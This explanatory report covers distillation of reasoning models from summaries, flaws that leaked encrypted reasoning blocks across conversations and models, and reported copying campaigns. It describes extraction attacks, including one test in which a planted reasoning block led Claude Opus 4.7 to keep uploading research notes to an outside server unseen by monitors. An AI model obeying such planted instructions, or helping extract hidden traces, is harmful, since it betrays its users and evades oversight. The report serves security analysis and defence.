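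Outside researchers also have trouble checking these summaries. Lu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, because they could record the original traces for comparison and because the major commercial providers' terms restrict extraction and the training of competing models. Customers of the commercial services have to rely on the providers' own descriptions, such as Anthropic's statement that its summaries preserve the key ideas.

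## Does showing only a summary prevent copying?

Showing only a summary makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. Two research groups used another model to fill in the reasoning that summaries leave out. Student models trained on the result got better at math and, in one group's tests, science. But OpenAI found that on long cybersecurity tasks, student models learned considerably more from exact traces than from summaries.

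### Reconstructing a trace

Explaining how to reach a known answer is much easier than finding the answer. For the vector problem described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini's summary gives the plan, and its reply gives the main equations and the result, k = −1/3. A model that often gets such problems wrong could still fill in the missing steps, because it is given the answer they must reach.

Zhang and colleagues call their version of this idea trace inversion. It needs a helper, which is a reasoning model whose traces anyone can read, and which can be much weaker than the model being copied. The helper's traces, together with summaries of them, provide examples of how a full trace relates to its summary. Another model learns from these examples to write the trace, by minimizing

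loss = −ln P(trace | question, answer, summary)

This is the fine-tuning loss from earlier, except that the helper model receives the answer and the summary before it writes the trace. Once trained, the helper can write traces for a stronger model's answers and summaries. Each reconstructed trace has the helper's style but leads to the stronger model's answer.

For the vector problem, the reconstructed trace restates the question, works out what "the same or opposite direction" means, and sets up the equations. Near the end, it checks whether a negative multiple counts as the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 mini's hidden trace may contain none of these steps. That matters little to someone copying the model, because Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a student model mainly needs steps that follow from each other.

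To measure how closely the reconstructions resembled real traces, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning, as the model to copy. The helper was DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real ones, and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared wording. A Qwen model that was asked for a trace without being trained on examples wrote only about 1,000 tokens and scored 35. Any two solutions to the same problem share many words, so these scores are weak evidence that the reasoning is the same.

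### How much students learn from reconstructed traces

A better test is whether a student model can learn from the reconstructed traces. The table shows the results of copying R1 with the weak helper and 10,000 questions. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and math problems.

| Student | Test | No training | Helper's own traces | Reconstructed R1 traces | Real R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
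| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 71% | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | JEEBench | 28% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LiveCodeBench | 29% | 23% | 31% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 42% | 49% | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JEEBench | 17% | 11% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveCodeBench | 13% | 9% | 9% | 10% |

JEEBench gives the clearest evidence that reconstruction works. Reconstructed traces gave the Qwen student about half the benefit of the real traces, and gave the Llama student all of it. The helper's own traces made both students worse, so the improvement must have come from R1's answers and summaries. On MATH-500, by contrast, the Llama student did almost as well with the helper's own traces as with the reconstructed ones, and nothing helped the Qwen student much. Neither real nor reconstructed traces helped the Llama student with coding.

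How impressive these results look depends heavily on the baseline. Training on R1's answers alone lowered the Qwen student's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Reconstruction gains almost 11 points over that student but less than one point over the untrained student. The untrained student is the fairer baseline, because a copier whose student got worse would just go back to the original. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the drop from answer-only training because it shows that the most obvious way to copy a model can make the student worse.

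The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, which comes from copying GPT-5.4 mini. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH-500 before either kind of training, 52.4% after training on reconstructed traces, and 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Training on reconstructed traces therefore improved its score by about 10 points, and the other 26 points of the gap between the two trained versions exist because training on summaries and answers made Llama worse.

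| Student | Test | No training | Summaries and answers | Reconstructed, weak helper | Reconstructed, R1 as helper | R1's own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 71.2% | 19.8% | 73.2% | 76.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | JEEBench | 28.3% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 42.1% | 16.4% | 48.3% | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JEEBench | 16.6% | 5.5% | 16.8% | 19.9% | 23.8% |

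The scores after training on summaries and answers are surprisingly low. Training on R1's answers with summaries written by a Qwen model did far less harm. The Qwen student still scored 63% on MATH-500 and the Llama student 46%. The students may have learned a habit from GPT-5.4 mini's output that ruined their answers, such as announcing a plan and not carrying it out, or giving results in a form the tests did not accept.

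The 52.4% result used R1 as the helper, so the copier already had R1's traces and could have trained Llama on them directly, which would have given 59.6% (last column). R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at math and science and better at coding, so someone with R1 had little reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini. With the weak helper, the largest gain over the untrained student was six points. Neither student improved at coding with either helper.

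The GPT-5.4 mini experiment therefore shows that the method works on a commercial service, but it doesn't show that a copier gains much they couldn't get elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when the model being copied is far stronger than any available helper. The R1 experiment comes closest to that situation, since R1 scored 87% on JEEBench and the weak helper scored 33%.

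### Adding reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their students right after fine-tuning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious copier would then use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek and other developers do with their own models. They trained students with distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning, using the same questions throughout. The teacher was usually a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

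The table gives average scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another collection of competition problems, Minerva Math.

| Student | No training | Distillation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
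| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best for all five students. It beat reinforcement learning alone by six or seven points for Gemma and Llama, but by only about one point or less for the Qwen students. The researchers lacked the computing power to try the combination on larger models. Among three students with seven or eight billion weights, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for two. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code and then make up its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit, while training on the teacher's traces removed it.

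DeepSeek got the opposite result with the 32-billion-weight Qwen models described earlier, but R1 was a much stronger teacher than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and AIME is harder than these tests. Javaheri and colleagues did find that a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning beat a student of R1 on the easier tests, 94% to 91%. But they capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which could lower the score of a student that had learned to write long traces. So reinforcement learning does not always beat distillation, but a copier who has the resources for both has good reason to use them.

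### Why distillation helps reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues explain the advantage of the combination using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows roughly how many problems the model can solve at all.

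Suppose one student always solves the same five of ten problems and never solves the others. Its pass@k is 50% for any number of attempts. Another student solves each problem 30% of the time, so its pass@1 is 30% but its pass@10 is 97%. The second student is less accurate on a single attempt, but it can produce correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward on all ten problems instead of five.

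A student needs at least one success on a problem to learn anything from it. If it solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in the 16 attempts DeepSeek used per question. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. An accuracy test right after distillation would hardly show the change, because the student would still be wrong 95% of the time.

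Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and calculated pass@k for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than distillation, but distillation gave a higher pass@k when k was large. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy and, in some cases, a higher pass@k than either method alone.

The two kinds of training have different effects because they penalize different things. Suppose a teacher solves an equation by factoring half the time and by substitution the other half, and consider two possible students:

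| | Factoring | Substitution | Wrong mixture of the two | Average fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% | 4.6 |
| Student B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.9 |

The fine-tuning loss is the average of −ln P over the teacher's two methods, where P is the probability that the student uses the method. Student B has the lower loss, even though it is wrong 20% of the time, because student A almost never uses substitution, which the teacher uses in half of its solutions. Reinforcement learning favors student A because it is always right, and does not penalize it for dropping substitution. But if another problem can only be solved by substitution, student B is much more likely to produce a correct attempt that reinforcement learning can reward. Javaheri and colleagues prove versions of these two tendencies, but they call their explanation of the pass@k results speculative.

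### Expanded summaries compared with full traces

Rough traces might be good enough if distillation is meant to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a simpler reconstruction method than Zhang's group used. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, expanded each summary into a full solution without any training for the task. The student was the untuned base version of the same model, and the training set had about 8,000 questions.

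They first used the 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher, whose full traces they had.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

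Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse on every test than the student trained on full traces. Afterwards, the two were about equal on Minerva Math and MATH-500, which is the paper's main result. That result leaves out GSM8K, where the student trained on expanded summaries was 12 points behind and did worse than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues focus on the harder tests because a copier would mostly want help with hard problems. They suspect the GSM8K gap arose because the training questions included too few easy ones.

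A second round of both kinds of training, on harder questions, removed the GSM8K gap. But the student trained on full traces now led by 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 difference is nine problems and could easily be chance, but full traces may have an advantage that appears only with more training or harder material.

Two further tests show that the student needed the information in the summaries, but in the form of worked solutions. When the expanding model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions gave no improvement over reinforcement learning alone. Training on the summaries without expanding them also gave essentially no improvement after reinforcement learning.

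The team repeated the attack on three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries their APIs return. For comparison, they obtained full traces from the Claude and GPT models through a security weakness, which they reported to the companies. Google had already fixed the weakness, so they could not make this comparison for Gemini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded summaries again performed about as well as those trained on full traces. On GSM8K, the expanded summaries were slightly worse than the full traces for GPT-5 mini but better for Claude.

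These results cover only math problems, and no student that went through both kinds of training had more than three billion weights. The match also depends on a single student model. Qwen students scored the same whether they trained on full traces, expanded summaries or neither, and two other small models, from the Gemma and Falcon families, were too weak for the attack to work.

The problems were also easy for the commercial models, so there was little reasoning to hide. Claude's traces had a median length of 175 tokens. One problem was to count the orders in which a person can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. Claude's summary contains the entire calculation, 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 210, so a model expanding it has almost nothing to reconstruct.

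The students also didn't learn anything that required a commercial teacher. After reinforcement learning, students trained on full traces from GPT-5 mini and Claude averaged 28.8% and 29.1% on the three tests, while the student of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 30.5%. The students were probably too small to learn the abilities that make the commercial models better, so the experiment can't show whether summaries would protect those abilities.

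### OpenAI's result on cybersecurity tasks

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, arguing that protecting exact traces matters for cybersecurity. The most detailed account of its experiment is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A teacher model comparable to GPT-6 Astra carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the full traces and another on the summaries that users can see, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning.

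OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. These are the students' scores at the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
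| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on one test and widened it on the other. If summaries were as good a starting point as full traces, both gaps should have shrunk toward zero. More reinforcement learning might still have narrowed them.

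The advantage of full traces also depended on how much reasoning the student could do. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that full traces did better but doesn't mention this exception. *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (webindia123, 2026) limits the advantage after reinforcement learning to larger reasoning budgets.

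The experiment shows that full traces are better than summaries, but not how much the student learned from the summaries. Measuring that would require the score of a student trained only with reinforcement learning, which 日本時事新聞 does not report. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries went from 1.5% to 30.6% through reinforcement learning, and it might have done nearly as well without the summaries.

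### Do the results conflict?

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Trace inversion | Expanded summaries | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student size | 7 and 8 billion weights | 3 billion | Not reported |
| Training tasks | Math, science, code, logic | Math | Programming and defensive security |
| Substitute for the full traces | Reconstructed traces | Expanded summaries | Summaries as users see them |
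| Reinforcement learning | None | Yes | A small amount |
| Compared with full traces | From much worse to equal, depending on the test | About equal on harder math | 8 to 10 points worse with the most reasoning |

The most important difference is what the students trained on. By the available accounts, OpenAI's student learned from the summaries as they were. Javaheri and colleagues also found that students trained on such summaries did much worse after reinforcement learning than students trained on full traces. The measurements are therefore consistent. A copier who simply trains on summaries loses most or all of the benefit of the traces in math, and a substantial part of it in cybersecurity.

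Javaheri and colleagues argue that any defense fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces, while OpenAI concludes that protecting the exact traces limits how much capability a copier can take. Each conclusion fits the tasks that group studied, but neither group tested expanded summaries on long tasks.

Expanding a summary into a full trace will probably work less well on long agentic tasks. A small model can already do the algebra needed to fill the gap between two equations. In a security task that takes hundreds of thousands of tokens, the valuable part of a trace may be the reasons for dropping one lead and pursuing another. A short summary would omit most of those decisions, and a weak model would have trouble generating sensible ones. But an agent working on a long task also shows its user intermediate results and actions. Javaheri and colleagues believe these reveal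 enough for a similar attack, but they did not test it.

Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also describes an evaluation of distillation. Javaheri and colleagues cite it as an example of testing a student straight after distillation, without any reinforcement learning. They warn that this can make a defense look stronger than it is, as their own results before and after reinforcement learning show. It can also make a defense look weaker than it is, since in OpenAI's ExploitBench result the benefit of hiding the traces grew with further training.

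### What a summary buys

The evidence suggests that showing only a summary mostly makes copying slower and more expensive, and the added cost can be small. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 answers with summaries, less than two cents each. Reconstructing the traces took more computing but no more requests to OpenAI. Reinforcement learning costs much more, but a company building a reasoning model would probably pay for it anyway.

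A copier can also make up for poorer examples by collecting more of them. With R1 as the helper, going from 5,000 to 15,000 GPT-5.4 mini outputs raised the Qwen student's score from 67% to 81% on MATH-500 and from 39% to 45% on JEEBench. Collecting more takes longer and gives the provider more chances to notice, so summaries work better alongside limits on large-scale collection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's newer methods cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

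Withholding the summary as well as the reasoning would give more protection. When Zhang and colleagues copied R1 with the weak helper and no summaries, the Qwen student scored 30% on JEEBench, compared with 28% before training and 36% when trained with summaries. Its MATH-500 score fell to 66%, lower than before training. Zhang and colleagues call this version effective because it beat training on answers alone, but a copier would have gained very little. With R1 as the helper, the summaries made much less difference.

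A provider can't withhold much more than this without making the product worse. As Javaheri and colleagues point out, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does someone who wants to train a model on proofs. GPT-5.4 mini's answer to the vector problem contains most of the algebra, so a reader would still see it if the provider removed the summary.

On long tasks, showing only a summary may do more than delay copying. The student model OpenAI trained on summaries lost 8 to 10 points, which is large compared with its final scores, and nobody has shown that a copier could recover those points by expanding the summaries. But this protection lasts only while the exact traces stay secret. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra's original defenses extracted reasoning from earlier requests 54% of the time.

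## How did hidden reasoning leak through the labs' own services?

In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models without breaking any encryption. All three companies gave customers encrypted copies of the traces. When a customer sent a copy back, the company's servers decrypted it for the model to read, even if the copy came from someone else's conversation or a different model. The researchers could therefore pass a well-guarded model's reasoning to a weaker model and get that model to write it out.

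### Why customers hold the encrypted traces

A language model API often keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software stores the conversation and sends all of it with every new request. This is a problem when the provider wants to keep the model's reasoning secret from the customer. For example, a model fixing a program may stop so that the customer's software can run a test. When the result arrives in the next request, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue.

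The provider encrypts the trace and sends this encrypted reasoning block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. It does this because storing the trace on its own servers would add cost, and because some customers choose a service that retains none of their data.

As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of the encryption, but the blocks behave as if the providers use a standard method called authenticated encryption. The encryption keeps the trace secret from anyone without the provider's key, and the authentication reveals any changes. When the provider creates a block, it calculates a tag, roughly as

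tag = MAC(key, header, encrypted trace)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a calculation that only someone with the key can do. The header holds details such as the model's name. When a block comes back, the server repeats the calculation and rejects the block if the new tag differs from the original, which it will if anyone has changed even one character.

A matching tag shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, but not that the block belongs in this conversation, because the calculation includes neither the user nor the earlier messages. An unforgeable concert ticket with no date has the same weakness, since its holder could use it at every concert.

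### The first warning

The cryptographer Matthew Green found this weakness over a weekend in May 2026, after an error message about a "signature" in Claude's reasoning made him curious. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs rejected reasoning blocks he had altered but accepted old, unaltered ones, even in other conversations and under other accounts. OpenAI's API also accepted them with other models, while Anthropic's did so less consistently. He concluded that each company probably used a single key to protect all its customers' reasoning.

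A model might still ignore a block that the API accepts. To check, Matthew Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then sent the resulting block from a different account. The number appeared in the new answer, although he hadn't asked for it in that conversation. But he couldn't extract secrets reliably, because when he had told the model to hide something from the user, it mostly did so even after he moved the block.

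Matthew Green also found a leak that better encryption wouldn't fix. A model reasons longer about some things than others, so an outsider who can make the amount of reasoning depend on a secret can learn about the secret without reading the trace. Green tested this on an eight-bit secret in a model's instructions, with ten trials per bit. Both the number of reasoning tokens and the response time revealed the bits.

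OpenAI told Matthew Green it couldn't reproduce his results. Anthropic saw no security implications in them, but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green called that a fine decision, but urged both companies to stop reasoning blocks from working across conversations and accounts before someone found a harmful use for them.

### Using a weaker model to read the trace

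Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), whose recovered traces Willison quoted, also found several such uses within weeks. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and published their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, in August.

The companies train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, and they filter requests and answers. Their cheaper models were less well protected, yet any model that continues from a reasoning trace has to read it decrypted. An attacker who could get a cheaper model to repeat a stronger model's trace would have that reasoning without asking the stronger model for it.

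The providers let blocks move between models so that a customer could switch models mid-task, or the provider could reroute a request, without losing the reasoning so far. In July, every Gemini model in the tests could read every other Gemini model's traces. The same was true of the Claude models, except that no other Claude model could read Claude Fable 5's traces. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read traces from all earlier GPT generations.

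Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces would have cost about $720 at the price of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the traces with the stronger model. An attacker could avoid that cost by collecting blocks that other people had published, and a provider monitoring its strongest model for suspicious requests would then see none.

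### Were the recovered traces genuine?

Unlike a decryption program, the weaker model reads the trace in a block and writes new text, so it could shorten, paraphrase or invent parts. The researchers had no original traces to compare with, but the APIs report how many reasoning tokens each request used, since customers pay for them. The researchers had the models solve 120 programming problems, decoded the traces, and counted the tokens in each decoded text the way they are counted for the original model. For most problems, this count was close to the reported one.

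Comparing the length of the decoded text with the token count reported by the API can detect a summary or a trace that breaks off early. If the API reports 6,000 tokens and the decoded text has 1,000, most of the trace is missing. But a paraphrase of about the same length would pass, and so would a trace with some wrong numbers in it. The check also assumes that the reported counts are exact. It is better evidence that the decoded traces were complete than that they were accurate word for word.

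That distinction may matter little for training a student model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students learned almost as much from traces with half the digits replaced as from intact ones. The distinction does matter for recovering a password, because one wrong character makes the result useless.

### Private data in published blocks

Developers often publish records of their AI agents' sessions so that others can study or reproduce the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code, data and models. They decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in the records and used a language model to search them for private data. They found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services.

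Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but a session can have many blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one item. Much of the personal information came from tests in which researchers had given an agent an invented person's details. But real users' sessions also leaked 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses and 36 postal addresses.

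People who publish such records often remove private data first, but a search for a password won't find it inside an encrypted block like the one in McCanna's logs. Users also can't remove part of a block, because the provider would then reject the rest. The only safe option was to delete every block before publishing.

Asking an agent to remove the secrets from a session could make the exposure worse, because the model would often reread the conversation and list them in its hidden reasoning. The visible text was then clean, but the new reasoning block contained everything the user had wanted to remove.

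The researchers recovered 704 distinct items of private data of all kinds from real users' sessions, and 64 of these appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Users may have deleted those 64 from the text before publishing it, or the model may have drawn on stored memories about the user. The 640 items that did appear in the conversation are the best evidence that the decoding was accurate, since a model inventing text would be very unlikely to produce a password that matched the conversation. The other 64 have no such confirmation, so some could be errors.

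These figures come only from sessions that people chose to publish, and the language model that flagged the items may have made mistakes. The researchers deleted the recovered secrets after counting them, so nobody can recheck the total. They expect unpublished records to contain more private data, because agents on people's own computers and in commercial services are more likely to handle sensitive information.

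### Harmful content and planted instructions

Recovered traces can also contain material that a model kept out of its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its decoded reasoning discussed how thieves exploit particular weaknesses. This supports OpenAI's original concern about showing users a trace that the company had not trained to follow its content policies.

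An attacker could also plant instructions in a block and publish it as part of a session. Someone who resumed that session would send the block to their own model, which might treat the instructions as its own earlier reasoning. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, a planted block led Claude Opus 4.7 to keep uploading a file of research notes to an outside server. The victim would see nothing suspicious in the conversation, and monitoring software that reads only visible text would miss the attack too.

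### Keeping a block in its place

The most thorough remedy is to store traces on the provider's servers. The customer would receive only a random identifier, and the server would look up the trace when the customer sent it back. As long as the server checked who was sending the identifier, an outsider would have nothing to decode. But the provider would have to store a huge amount of text, and customers who want no data retained would need another arrangement.

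The alternative is to leave the blocks with customers but tie each one to its origin. The tag would then be roughly

tag = MAC(key, header, user, model, hash of earlier messages, encrypted trace)

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the messages change. The server would fill in the user, model and messages from the request it had just received, so a block from anywhere else would fail the check. Each of these additions blocks a different misuse:

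| Misuse | What the block must be tied to |
|---|---|
| Decoding a block from another person's published session | The user |
| Giving a strong model's block to a weaker model | The model |
| Moving a block into an invented conversation | The earlier messages |
| Getting a model to repeat its reasoning in the original conversation | Nothing prevents this |

Tying a block to the earlier messages isn't enough. A published session usually includes those messages, so a stranger could reproduce the conversation exactly and add a question at the end.

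These ties also interfere with legitimate uses, such as switching models, correcting an earlier message or shortening a long conversation. As the last row shows, they can't protect a trace from the model that is supposed to read it, which is why Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning at best "semi-hidden". Providers therefore need to train every model that can read traces, including the cheap ones, to refuse to repeat them. A provider could instead delete the trace after each reply, but the model would have to continue without it.

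### What the providers changed

All three companies acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks it described had stopped working by August 2026. By then, others had used the same weakness. In July, the operators of a campaign against OpenAI moved blocks between conversations to recover the reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break the company's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

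Anthropic described its changes in October. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic's older models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, and only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for that request. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic also added two stages of classifiers to catch extraction attempts, and says they block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

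Anthropic also reported that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The gap is about the same size as in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment.

Anthropic reported a 90% to 99% drop in the data distillers collect. According to 日本時事新聞, that figure applies to Anthropic's own platform, so it may not hold for Claude models that customers use through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic also presumably can't count extraction it fails to detect.

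OpenAI made similar changes for GPT-6.2. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can't read newer models' traces. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse extraction attempts and added classifiers that check requests and answers. As O'Shei explains, these classifiers also check what the model sends to external tools, since a model could otherwise write its reasoning there.

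Honest developers can also lose reasoning their applications need. According to 日本時事新聞, even trimming the output of an old test can make the API discard later reasoning. The model then has to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation but never rewriting it. Developers who need to shorten one can use OpenAI's compaction feature, which condenses a long conversation without losing the reasoning that follows.

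### The compaction flaw

Compaction also had a flaw, which could have allowed large-scale distillation of leading models, according to Tim Becker of the security company Xint in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (October 26, 2026). *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) says the flaw gave access to raw traces that OpenAI normally withholds from API customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the researchers could move traces between models, a technique that the attack reported by Panfilov's group also relied on.

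Panfilov and colleagues had warned in August that compaction would make it hard to tie a block strictly to its conversation. A compacted conversation no longer contains the original messages, so the server can't check them against the old fingerprint. The provider has to make an exception for its own compaction feature, and a mistake in that exception can undo the protection.

### OpenAI's test of its new defenses

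In November, OpenAI published results for automated attacks on two of its models. Six AI models carried out the attacks. They could see only what an outside user sees, and they adapted to the target's replies. The table, based on the account in 日本時事新聞, shows the average success rates.

| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defenses |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
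| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Suppose each successful attack yields one usable trace. Collecting 1,000 traces, the number Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their student model, would have taken about 1,900 attacks on earlier requests to GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it would take about 500,000, which would be far more expensive and much easier to notice. Attacking the current request is now easier and would take about 110,000 attempts. This makes sense because tying blocks to their conversations doesn't stop a model from repeating reasoning it has just produced.

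The model and its defenses both changed between the two columns, so the results don't show how much each new safeguard contributed. The results are also averaged over six attackers, so one may have done much better than the rest. Attackers that work by varying their requests may miss a design flaw like the one in compaction, which took security researchers to find. OpenAI ran the test itself and, unlike Anthropic, didn't report how often its defenses block legitimate requests. The test covers only the extraction of hidden traces, not copying by training on answers or expanding the summaries.

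## What is known about real copying campaigns?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have all reported campaigns to copy American language models. Their accounts leave little doubt that people tried to copy models on a very large scale in 2026 and that some of them wanted reasoning traces. It is much less clear how many traces anyone obtained or how much the traces improved any rival model.

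### The first reports

On February 12, 2026, Google described an attempt to get full reasoning traces from its Gemini models, which normally show customers only summaries. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts covering a wide variety of tasks. Google concluded that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces, but it doesn't report how many requests succeeded.

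Google blamed companies and researchers around the world for attempts like this one, without naming any. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and Mahmood's (2026) *Written testimony* for the House Select Committee on China nevertheless list Google among the firms that accused Chinese companies in February.

OpenAI sent that committee a memo on the same day as Google's report. In a passage quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation. Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the memo, adds that OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. The passages quoted in the press describe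 how DeepSeek's staff got access but don't give the amount of output they collected.

Anthropic published numbers eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is presumably one request and its reply.)

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
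|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading, and answers to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision, and later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers accessed it through resellers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

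### Larger campaigns over the summer

In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* later covered seven Chinese developers and gave a far higher figure for Alibaba.

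| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Got Claude to write out its reasoning in its answers, and trained Qwen models on the text |
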